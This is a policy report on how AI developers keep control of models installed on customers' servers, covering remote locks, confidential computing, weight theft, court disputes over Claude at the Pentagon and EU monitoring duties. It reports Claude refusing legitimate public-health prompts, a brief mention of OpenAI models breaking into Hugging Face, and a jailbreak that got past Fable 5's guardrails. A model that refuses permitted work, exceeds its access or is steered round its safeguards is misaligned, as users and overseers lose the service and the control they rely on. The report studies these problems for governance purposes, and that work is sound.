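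The hospital could ask for a 14-day grace period, but that would also give a hostile customer 14 more days to use the model. Keeping a simpler, unlocked model as a backup is probably better, because it protects patients without delaying withdrawal of the main model.

### Google and Microsoft at customer sites

Google's connected version of Gemini is the clearest working example of a remote lock. According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, the customer buys a Google-certified server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software. The server must maintain a constant "heartbeat" with Google. If the heartbeat is lost for 30 minutes, the protected machines running Gemini shut down until the connection returns.

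Google is less strict with other software. Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* lets ordinary programs on its customer-site clusters run for up to seven days without a connection. Google says the stricter check on Gemini protects the security and integrity of the software, and does not describe it as a way to stop misuse. The Gemini service entered public preview in September 2025, and its documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by the standards of late 2026.

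An air-gapped server can't send a heartbeat. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites in August 2025. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to stop using the software and delete every copy when the subscription ends. This is a contractual obligation, like those in Mistral's and Cohere's contracts, and it is unclear whether a technical lock also enforces it.

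Cirrascale, a cloud company that works with Google, makes stronger claims for its air-gapped Gemini server. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says the weights stay in memory that empties when the power goes off. He also says that if someone tampers with the protection, the machine shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who can never connect get a new version of the model by swapping the whole server. Driggers is selling the product, and he doesn't explain how a disconnected hospital would get the model back after a power cut.

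Microsoft puts more emphasis on uninterrupted operations, which it presents as a benefit of Foundry Local's ability to run large models at fully disconnected sites (Microsoft, 2026). ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that Microsoft offers this only to "qualified customers", so it has at least some chance to vet them. Microsoft's security guidance from September 2026 warns that disconnected sites can't rely on live revocation and have to enforce their rules locally.

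### What Cohere, IBM and Mistral do with it

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service uses confidential computing to prevent Cohere from reading customers' prompts. The customer's software encrypts each prompt so that it can be decrypted only inside a protected computing environment. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties the customer doesn't have to trust. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the company can still see which model a request is for, when it arrives and how much data it contains.

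Cohere's service, which is in beta, shows that a developer can collect usage totals without collecting prompts. Leaving out prompts is good for privacy, but it removes most of the information a developer would need to detect misuse. Cohere presents the totals as a limit on what it learns, not as a safety report. Cohere can still stop the service because it runs on infrastructure that Cohere manages.

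Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, describes a design much like NVIDIA's in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*. The model provider's key reaches the customer's machine only after attestation succeeds. Mistral's terms for private customers rely on audits and watermarks, which cannot stop a copy from running.

A lock is useful only for models that a developer keeps closed. It would add little to the three companies' open-weight models, because a customer could download an unlocked copy instead.

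### Speed, physical access and purpose

Confidential computing slows a model down only slightly if engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, but standard software lost 30–40% because of avoidable settings. The GPUs calculated just as fast with the protection on, and nearly all the delay came from encrypting what passed between chips. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, and they didn't test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

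NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with this protection on, though its results for one large model show losses of 1–7.5%, depending on the workload. A bank could accept any of these losses. Replacing its servers might be a bigger obstacle, because the protection needs recent chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that attestation could help govern AI, but acknowledges that most hardware can't yet do everything this would require.

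Confidential computing has known security gaps, and some matter more at a customer's site than in a developer's data centre. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through clues such as timing or power use), flaws in the approved software, and a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key server. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone who can probe the hardware could recover readable weights from a GPU's memory, even with confidential computing on.

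A customer with an on-premises server has the machine to itself for years. Few hospitals would have the skill or motive to probe its chips, but a hostile government might have both. Hardware protection is therefore strong against an ordinary administrator but weaker against the customers developers should worry about most.

Even a perfect lock on the model wouldn't show the developer why someone was using it. A fraud investigator and a fraudster could run the same approved software and produce the same measurement. Microsoft similarly notes that protecting an AI agent's model from its host doesn't limit what the model can do through the tools it is allowed to use. It recommends a separate program, outside the model, that permits only listed actions and requires independent approval for the most serious ones. A developer could include that program in the approved package to stop an agent from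 sending an unauthorised payment, but this wouldn't prevent a chemist from asking the model for dangerous advice and writing down the answer.

### Theft of weights from customer sites

Someone who steals a readable copy of the weights can run the model past its expiry date and without the required guard model, and can weaken its refusals. NVIDIA, which sells chips that reduce this risk, calls theft by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Microsoft distinguishes between stealing stored files or keys and stealing decrypted weights from the memory of a compromised program. Encryption protects the stored file, but only confidential computing offers much protection once the model is running. In a private deployment with neither, anyone who administers the server could copy the weights.

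Every customer holds the same model, so the risk of theft grows with the number of sites, and one careless site can expose the model even if the others are careful. If a developer supplies 100 sites and each has an illustrative 1% chance of a theft in a given year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels by the attackers a system should probably be able to stop:

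| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A system that meets one security level (SL) should also stop the attackers covered by lower levels. A well-run bank might reach SL2 or SL3 for a model on its own servers, while a small biotechnology company might not reach SL2. Confidential computing helps most against insiders, who are a particular problem because the people who administer the server are best placed to copy the weights.

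RAND recommended confidential computing, but it also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Private deployment instead spreads copies across customers' systems. A developer that wanted RAND's security level 4 (SL4) for its most dangerous model would find it very hard to deliver that model to dozens of customers, however well the hardware protected the weights. For an ordinary business model, or one whose weights are already public, security level 2 (SL2) may be enough.

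### Could the lock harm the customer?

A remote lock gives the developer back the power to cut customers off. The developer could use it to force through a price rise, or a government could order the developer to use it. Criminals who stole the key that signs licences or took the renewal service offline might also be able to stop the model at many sites. With Google's 30-minute limit, cutting one customer's internet connection would be enough to stop that customer's model.

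The customer must also run sealed software inside its own network. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a malicious software package from the model's developer. High-security customers may therefore want to review the source code themselves or have an outside auditor review it. They can also control the network around the sealed area, and an air-gapped site can at least prevent the software from sending data out.

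Some of these dangers are avoidable. The contract could limit the reasons for refusing a renewal and require notice except in an emergency. The developer could also give a spare licence-signing key to an independent body in the customer's country, so that this body could renew the licence if the developer went bankrupt or refused without a valid reason. A ministry would find that much easier to accept than giving a foreign company sole power to shut the model off. But the independent body would need to judge safety claims quickly and protect the key, and the developer could no longer withdraw the model on its own.

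Whether the lock is worthwhile depends mostly on the model. If a closed model could give serious help with a biological weapon, the ability to withdraw it would easily justify a few days without it, provided the customer had a backup for essential work. For a model that summarises contracts no better than one anybody can download, the lock would add a new way for the customer's systems to fail and prevent very little misuse.

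## What have real disputes shown about control after delivery?

Disputes since 2025 show that developers have very little power over software running on a customer's machines. Anthropic told a court that it could neither see nor stop Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Microsoft couldn't check how the Israeli military used software on the military's own servers. Companies that host a service can act much faster. Microsoft cut off some of an Israeli military unit's cloud services after journalists linked those services to mass surveillance. But customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access to two of Anthropic's models because of a US government order.

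### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplies the model, either to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

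On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of Pentagon contracts and Pentagon contractors' military work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, explained the reasons in a memo, writing that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

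Anthropic made its denial in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April. The company says that once Claude is running in classified Pentagon systems, Anthropic has no access to the model, cannot see how anyone uses it and has no "back door or remote kill switch". It says it can't change the model without the Pentagon's knowledge and approval. It also says it can influence a model only before delivery, and that the government then tests each version before using it. Michael had also told the court that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that such engineers get access only if the Pentagon grants it, and that they work under Pentagon oversight.

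These statements come from opponents in a lawsuit, in which Anthropic needed to show that it couldn't sabotage anything and the Pentagon needed to justify the ban. Anthropic's account has held up better so far. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in a parallel case in San Francisco that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access", because the government had backed away from its claim. Lin relied on the parties' evidence rather than an inspection, but the Pentagon controls the systems and had strong reason to produce any contrary evidence it had.

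The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described a safeguard on these networks that only the customer can use. Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version of Claude, records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. If a Pentagon employee repeatedly asked for something forbidden, the evidence might be in a log that Anthropic would never see.

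Anthropic's statement applies to classified military networks, not to ordinary business customers. Lin noted that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

Anthropic couldn't see how the model was used, so it had to rely on what it heard from others. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the question as a sign of hostility. A developer that has to ask customers about misuse may therefore damage its relationship with them by doing so.

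### Two courts, two answers

The two lawsuits have so far produced opposite rulings. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

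The appeals court did not need to find that Anthropic could shut off its model remotely to rule for the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the lawyers "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability instead, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In his majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

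This worry concerns limits built into the model, which remain in place after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. Lin's order describes one such incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

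Anthropic lost the ability to enforce its rules when it delivered the model, but the Pentagon still treated those rules as a threat and did not feel independent of its supplier.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to the limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disputed.

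OpenAI called its limits on the Pentagon's use of its model "more enforceable" because of where the model runs and who looks after it. The Pentagon gets the model only through the cloud, with filters that OpenAI runs and can update. OpenAI doesn't supply copies for "edge" devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and OpenAI safety researchers with clearances are also involved. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

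In theory, this gives OpenAI several chances to notice a forbidden use that Anthropic would have missed. A filter might flag a request to track a list of Americans, a researcher could investigate the request, and OpenAI could change the filter the next day to catch similar ones.

Domestic surveillance is still hard for the filters to detect, because a request to match phone records with travel bookings looks much the same whether the people are foreign suspects or American protesters. On 2 March OpenAI added wording that bans "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. The amendment is clearer than the original text, but an analyst's intent is hard to detect with software. The parties also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement, a requirement that is easier to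 check.

OpenAI's argument about weapons is only partly convincing. The company says fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device itself, so cloud-only access rules them out. That makes sense for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but a model in the cloud might still be able to choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. The contract would not necessarily forbid this, because it bans independent control of weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

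Outsiders can't verify most of this. OpenAI published extracts from the contract but not the full text. It says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later relaxes them, but the extracts don't clearly say so. OpenAI also hasn't explained:

- which requests the filters block
- who reads the alerts on a classified network
- whether its cleared staff can stop a task or only advise on it

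OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It means independently of the Pentagon, so the public still has to trust OpenAI. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's filters as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing about a rival that had just won a Pentagon deal, and he may have known little about how the filters worked.

Keeping the model in the cloud therefore lets a developer check whether a customer keeps its promises, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to check the developer's own promises.

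### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft began a review after employees and news reports raised concerns that the Israeli military was using the company's cloud and AI products in the war in Gaza. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza.

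Microsoft also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices, and that this was normal for on-premises software. Nor could it see the Israeli defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds. The review's finding of "no evidence" therefore did not cover some of the places where evidence was most likely to be.

In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* jointly reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft had not discovered the project in its first review, even though the recordings were on its own servers. It then opened a second review.

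In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from opening the customer's files, so it relied on its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. Smith credited the journalists with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

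Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It did not end all its business with the ministry, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, apparently to another American cloud company, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's services.

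A company may not see what happens on machines it owns. In this case, a promise of confidentiality kept Microsoft from reading what was stored on its machines, much as zero data retention limits an AI developer's view of prompts. Microsoft needed outsiders to tell it where to look. Once it knew, it could switch the services off because it hosted them. If the same unit had run the same software in its own data centre, Microsoft could have complained, refused to renew a contract or withheld updates, but it would have had no service to disable.

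### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two of its newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Fable was built on Mythos 5, a more restricted model, and had guardrails to block public access to Mythos's most powerful hacking abilities. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed.

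David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the model's guardrails. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed an export control on 12 June. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

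Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. It called the technique narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and point out weaknesses. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same result. Anthropic argued that a problem of this kind did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. Sacks replied that it was hard to call a way of operating a cyberweapon anything but serious.

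According to Tom's Hardware, the news organisation Semafor cited unnamed sources who said that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told the government about the flaw. The sources also said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the flaw. Sacks denied that the order was related to the administration's earlier disputes with the company.

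Tom's Hardware reports that the government ordered both models disabled worldwide. It is less clear whether the order itself required Anthropic to cut off Americans, since export controls normally restrict access by foreigners. Either way, businesses that relied on Fable lost access to it.

Anthropic's control of the servers made the suspension possible, but whether the suspension was a success for safety depends on who was right about the flaw. If Sacks was right, a single order took a dangerous tool away from everyone within about a day, including people who had already learned to misuse it. The air-gapped site in the earlier example, by contrast, needed 130 days to deal with a flaw. If Anthropic was right, a huge number of customers lost a useful model over a weakness that its competitors shared.

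A customer or a criminal with their own copy of Fable could have kept using it during the suspension, unless the copy had a lock that depended on Anthropic.

When the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it had far more time to prepare than Fable's commercial users did. Trump's February order gave it up to six months to switch to other suppliers, and Anthropic had no way to end that period early on classified networks. But running a model privately doesn't protect a customer from its own government. Several US agencies blocked Claude within hours or days of Trump's order, even though Anthropic hadn't withdrawn it.

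It is not known how many customers, if any, moved to self-hosted models in response to the June suspension. Mistral's and Cohere's funding rounds that autumn are weak evidence of such a shift, because both companies were already growing quickly. A company worried about another suspension could instead open an account with a second developer and test its software with both models, which is much cheaper than self-hosting.

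### Is the developer's control a risk to the customer?

Mistral's Arthur Mensch warned against relying on a supplier that can cut off access. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, makes a similar argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer planning an operation needs to know in advance whether the software will follow instructions.

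In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised a related danger, the "very real prospect of new red lines". Planning around two fixed restrictions is much easier for an organisation than planning around a supplier that might add a third in the middle of a war. A developer that hosts the model could start enforcing a new rule overnight.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives this view legal force, at least for now. Anthropic had argued that a supply-chain risk meant sabotage or other hostile acts, not openly negotiated terms. The majority held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her warning that a contractor now counts as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" limits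 that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.

If the ruling stands, it could discourage developers from building the controls that would make their promises to the public believable. A company hoping for military contracts might decide that being able to enforce its rules is a business risk.

The Pentagon could have avoided Anthropic's restrictions by buying from another supplier. Lin stressed that it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Most businesses have the same freedom before they sign a contract. Their main risk comes later, once they have built their systems around one model and switching would take months. Contractual limits on suspension, like those suggested earlier for remote locks, would reduce that risk, but an order like the one in June would probably override them.

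The Pentagon doesn't seem to object to every kind of developer control. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the military. Yet if OpenAI's description of its agreement is accurate, OpenAI can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the model. That would give it more practical power to interrupt a military task than Anthropic had over Claude on classified networks. But OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic would accept only with its two exceptions.

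## What do international commitments and laws require of a developer that cannot monitor use?

The Seoul commitments and the main AI safety laws in Europe, California and New York don't require developers to monitor how customers use a model on infrastructure they control. They mostly require a developer to assess the risks before delivery and to report serious incidents once it knows about them. The EU's rules go furthest, because they can require a developer to recall a model whose risks have become unacceptable. But this duty covers only the most advanced models, and there is no public evidence that any current Cohere, IBM or Mistral model is one of them.

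### Seoul promises that outlast delivery

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which continues after a customer installs the model. According to the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, they also promised to monitor how close a model is to crossing a risk threshold, to check that their safeguards are still adequate, and to add more if necessary.

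A developer can do much of this with its own copy of the model. If someone publishes a new trick for getting past refusals, Cohere can try it on the version it delivered to a bank last year. But Cohere can't learn from testing its own copy whether the bank has switched off its guard model or weakened the refusals by fine-tuning.

The commitments don't mention monitoring customers' use, recalling a model or reporting incidents. The promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks applies before delivery. A developer that discovered such risks later would have to stop deploying the model further, but the commitments don't require it to retrieve the copies customers already have.

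The wording on theft is less clear. The companies promised robust security controls for "unreleased" weights and, in a separate passage, promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights. A closed model on a bank's server is still proprietary, but a developer could argue that the weights stopped being "unreleased" when it gave them to the bank.

The companies also promised that details they can't publish would be shared with trusted bodies, including their home governments (Canada for Cohere, the United States for IBM and France for Mistral). A government could use this promise to ask how many private copies exist and what protects them, but because the commitments are voluntary, it couldn't penalise a company for refusing.

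### Which models fall under the EU's strictest rules?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts and endorsed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Cohere, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

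The safety chapter is for models with systemic risk, which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 and one of Anthropic's Claude 4 models as examples, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies may sign the chapter even if they don't have such a model and don't intend to develop one, so a signature doesn't show that the chapter applies to a company's models.

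Mistral doesn't classify its recent Large and Medium models as having systemic risk, but it has written contract terms for models with systemic risk, which suggests that it expects to sell one. IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model is very unlikely to be classified that way, since much larger models are far more capable. Cohere's most powerful models are harder to judge from outside, but they also compete with stronger ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

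With some exceptions, developers of less advanced models still have to document them for regulators and for companies that build products with them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers this duty. The documentation can help a bank understand a Cohere model, but it doesn't show Cohere how the bank uses the model.

### Monitoring and recall under the EU code

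The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to carry out "appropriate" post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5. They must consider a list of methods but need not use any particular one. The methods include collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, searching public forums and known malware for signs of use, and keeping logs in a way that protects privacy. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe. A developer can do most of this without entering a customer's network.

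The rule is stricter for a developer's own products. If a signatory provides or deploys an AI system that contains its model, its monitoring must cover the model as part of that system. Mistral would probably be providing a system if it installed a finished assistant on a bank's servers, but probably not if it supplied only the weights and the software that serves them and the bank built its own assistant.

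Mistral's duties could therefore depend on how much of the product it builds, even though it sees none of the bank's prompts either way. This reading is untested. The measure also doesn't specify what a developer must record, so Mistral might argue that usage totals and regular meetings with the bank are enough.

The chapter defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the developer stops offering the model on the market. An air-gapped site could keep its copy running for years after monitoring ends.

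Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and the conditions under which their justification would fail. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that changes in use or other developments have seriously undermined that justification. But a developer that has promised not to look at customers' prompts may never have such grounds.

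Measure 4.2 allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they no longer do, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". In ordinary product safety law, withdrawing a product means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means getting back the units customers already have. A developer can stop supplying a model without anyone's help, but to recall a private copy it needs the customer's cooperation or a technical lock.

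The chapter doesn't require developers to build such a lock before delivery, but it does require a safety margin that allows for people bypassing or disabling safeguards. A developer that can't recall its model should arguably have to show that the risks would be acceptable even if every private copy stayed in use. This would be easy to show for a model that adds little to what is already available, but hard for one that could help with a biological weapon.

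Measure 5.1 also deals with private deployment before delivery. It requires safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer couldn't justify delivering a model on the basis of filters that run only on its own servers. The developer could count a guard model supplied to the customer as a safeguard, since the chapter's examples of safeguards include tools for other organisations. It would still have to consider how easily the customer could remove the guard model.

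### Responsibility for delivered weights

Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect a model's weights until anyone can download them or the developer has securely deleted them. Delivering a copy to one customer meets neither condition, so the developer remains responsible for protecting the weights while they are in the customer's data centre.

The chapter's appendix gives specific measures. They include:

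- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption during storage and transport
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- restricted physical access to the machines, with regular inspections

A developer can keep the register itself, but it would need the customer to report copying, control physical access and admit inspectors. Signatories may instead use other measures that achieve the same objectives. They must also consider insiders and outside attackers. The chapter describes these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

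The appendix refers to "unreleased" weights, as the Seoul commitments do. A developer might use that word to argue that the measures don't apply to copies delivered to customers, but Commitment 6 itself is fairly clear that only public release or deletion ends the duty.

A model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The duty also ends for models whose weights Mistral, Cohere and IBM publish.

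### When do the reporting deadlines start?

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report on a serious incident within a period that depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment

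Each period for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, but the customer's knowledge doesn't start the period. The developer must look for incidents in police reports, news and social media, and must tell customers and others how to report them.

The developer must eventually provide an analysis of the causes, including the prompts that led to the harmful output. In a private deployment, only the customer has those prompts, but the developer can still comply by recording in its report that some information is missing. In their preamble, Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of an incident, and they call for record-keeping in advance. They also suggest information-sharing agreements with licensees and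 companies that build on the model. The contractual duty to keep logs, suggested earlier, would serve that purpose well.

### Mistral Medium 3.5 at an air-gapped power company

Suppose Mistral Medium 3.5 did count as a model with systemic risk, and a European electricity company ran it at an air-gapped control centre, in an assistant that Mistral built. The table shows which of the code's duties Mistral could meet there, assuming the copy has no technical lock.

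| Duty | Can Mistral meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and judge its risks before delivery | Yes | Mistral has its own copy |
| Build robust safeguards into the model | Yes, if the training withstands tampering | Mistral can test this before delivery |
| Keep filters running at the site | Only through the customer | The company's administrators control the servers |
| Collect feedback and search public sources | Yes | Neither requires access to the site |
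| Monitor the model inside the assistant | Only through the customer | The logs stay at the site |
| Update the risk report when use changes | Only through the customer | Mistral may not know about the change |
| Stop supplying the model | Yes | Mistral controls its own sales and downloads |
| Recall the copy at the site | Only through the customer, and impossible if the company refuses | Mistral has no connection to the servers |
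| Recall copies that strangers have downloaded | Impossible | Mistral doesn't know where they all are |
| Protect the weights | No duty | The weights are already public |
| Investigate an incident at the site | Only through the customer | The company has the prompts and answers |
| Report an incident on time | Yes, once Mistral knows about it | The deadline starts with Mistral's own knowledge |

If the weights were closed and the model were at least as capable as every open-weight model, Mistral would also have to protect the copy at the control centre, and would have to rely on the company for nearly all of the daily work.

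A report can be late even if everybody meets their deadlines. Suppose the assistant gives an engineer a wrong instruction on day 0, and the resulting fault destroys several transformers. The company first blames the engineer and realises on day 10 that the model was involved. Mistral's terms for systemic-risk models give the company 48 hours to tell Mistral, which hears about it on day 12. Mistral then has two days to send its initial report, so the AI Office receives it on day 14. If nobody at the company had checked the log, Mistral would probably have had nothing to report.

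Mistral tells these customers that they shouldn't normally report incidents directly to regulators. This seems compatible with the code, which lets a developer direct such reports either to itself or to the authorities. In the example, though, the company could have told the AI Office on day 10, four days before Mistral did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum is a serious threat to a growing developer because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with less than €500 million. For a company with €250 million, it would be 6% of turnover.

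The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions. A developer ordered to recall a model would have a strong reason to press its customers to comply, but the order wouldn't give it access to their servers.

These powers already cover models released since August 2025, including Medium 3.5. Developers have until 2027 to bring older models into compliance, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. When overseeing signatories, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

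The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit, which handles technical checks, had 36 people shortly before the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That may be enough to examine the documents of a few large developers, but not to inspect many private deployments.

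The Commission can also learn about problems from people outside the developer. It has opened separate channels for public complaints, complaints from companies that build on a model, and confidential reports from people who work with AI developers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes these channels. A victim of misuse at a bank could therefore complain without waiting for the bank or the developer to act.

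In the same article, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models from a company blog post. That incident began with models under OpenAI's own control. With a private deployment, the Commission may have to wait for the customer to tell the developer about an incident first.

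### Why California and New York may not cover these companies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deployment to include making such a model available to someone else to use, modify or copy. A developer therefore deploys a model when it delivers the weights to a bank, just as it does when it offers the model on its own servers. A delivery made mainly so that the other party can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

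Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it before deployment, including its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

None of this requires a developer to monitor private copies. But a large developer that promised to monitor every use would break the law if it then delivered copies it couldn't monitor, so a company that planned to sell private deployments would have a reason to promise less. It would also have to describe its safeguards accurately, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

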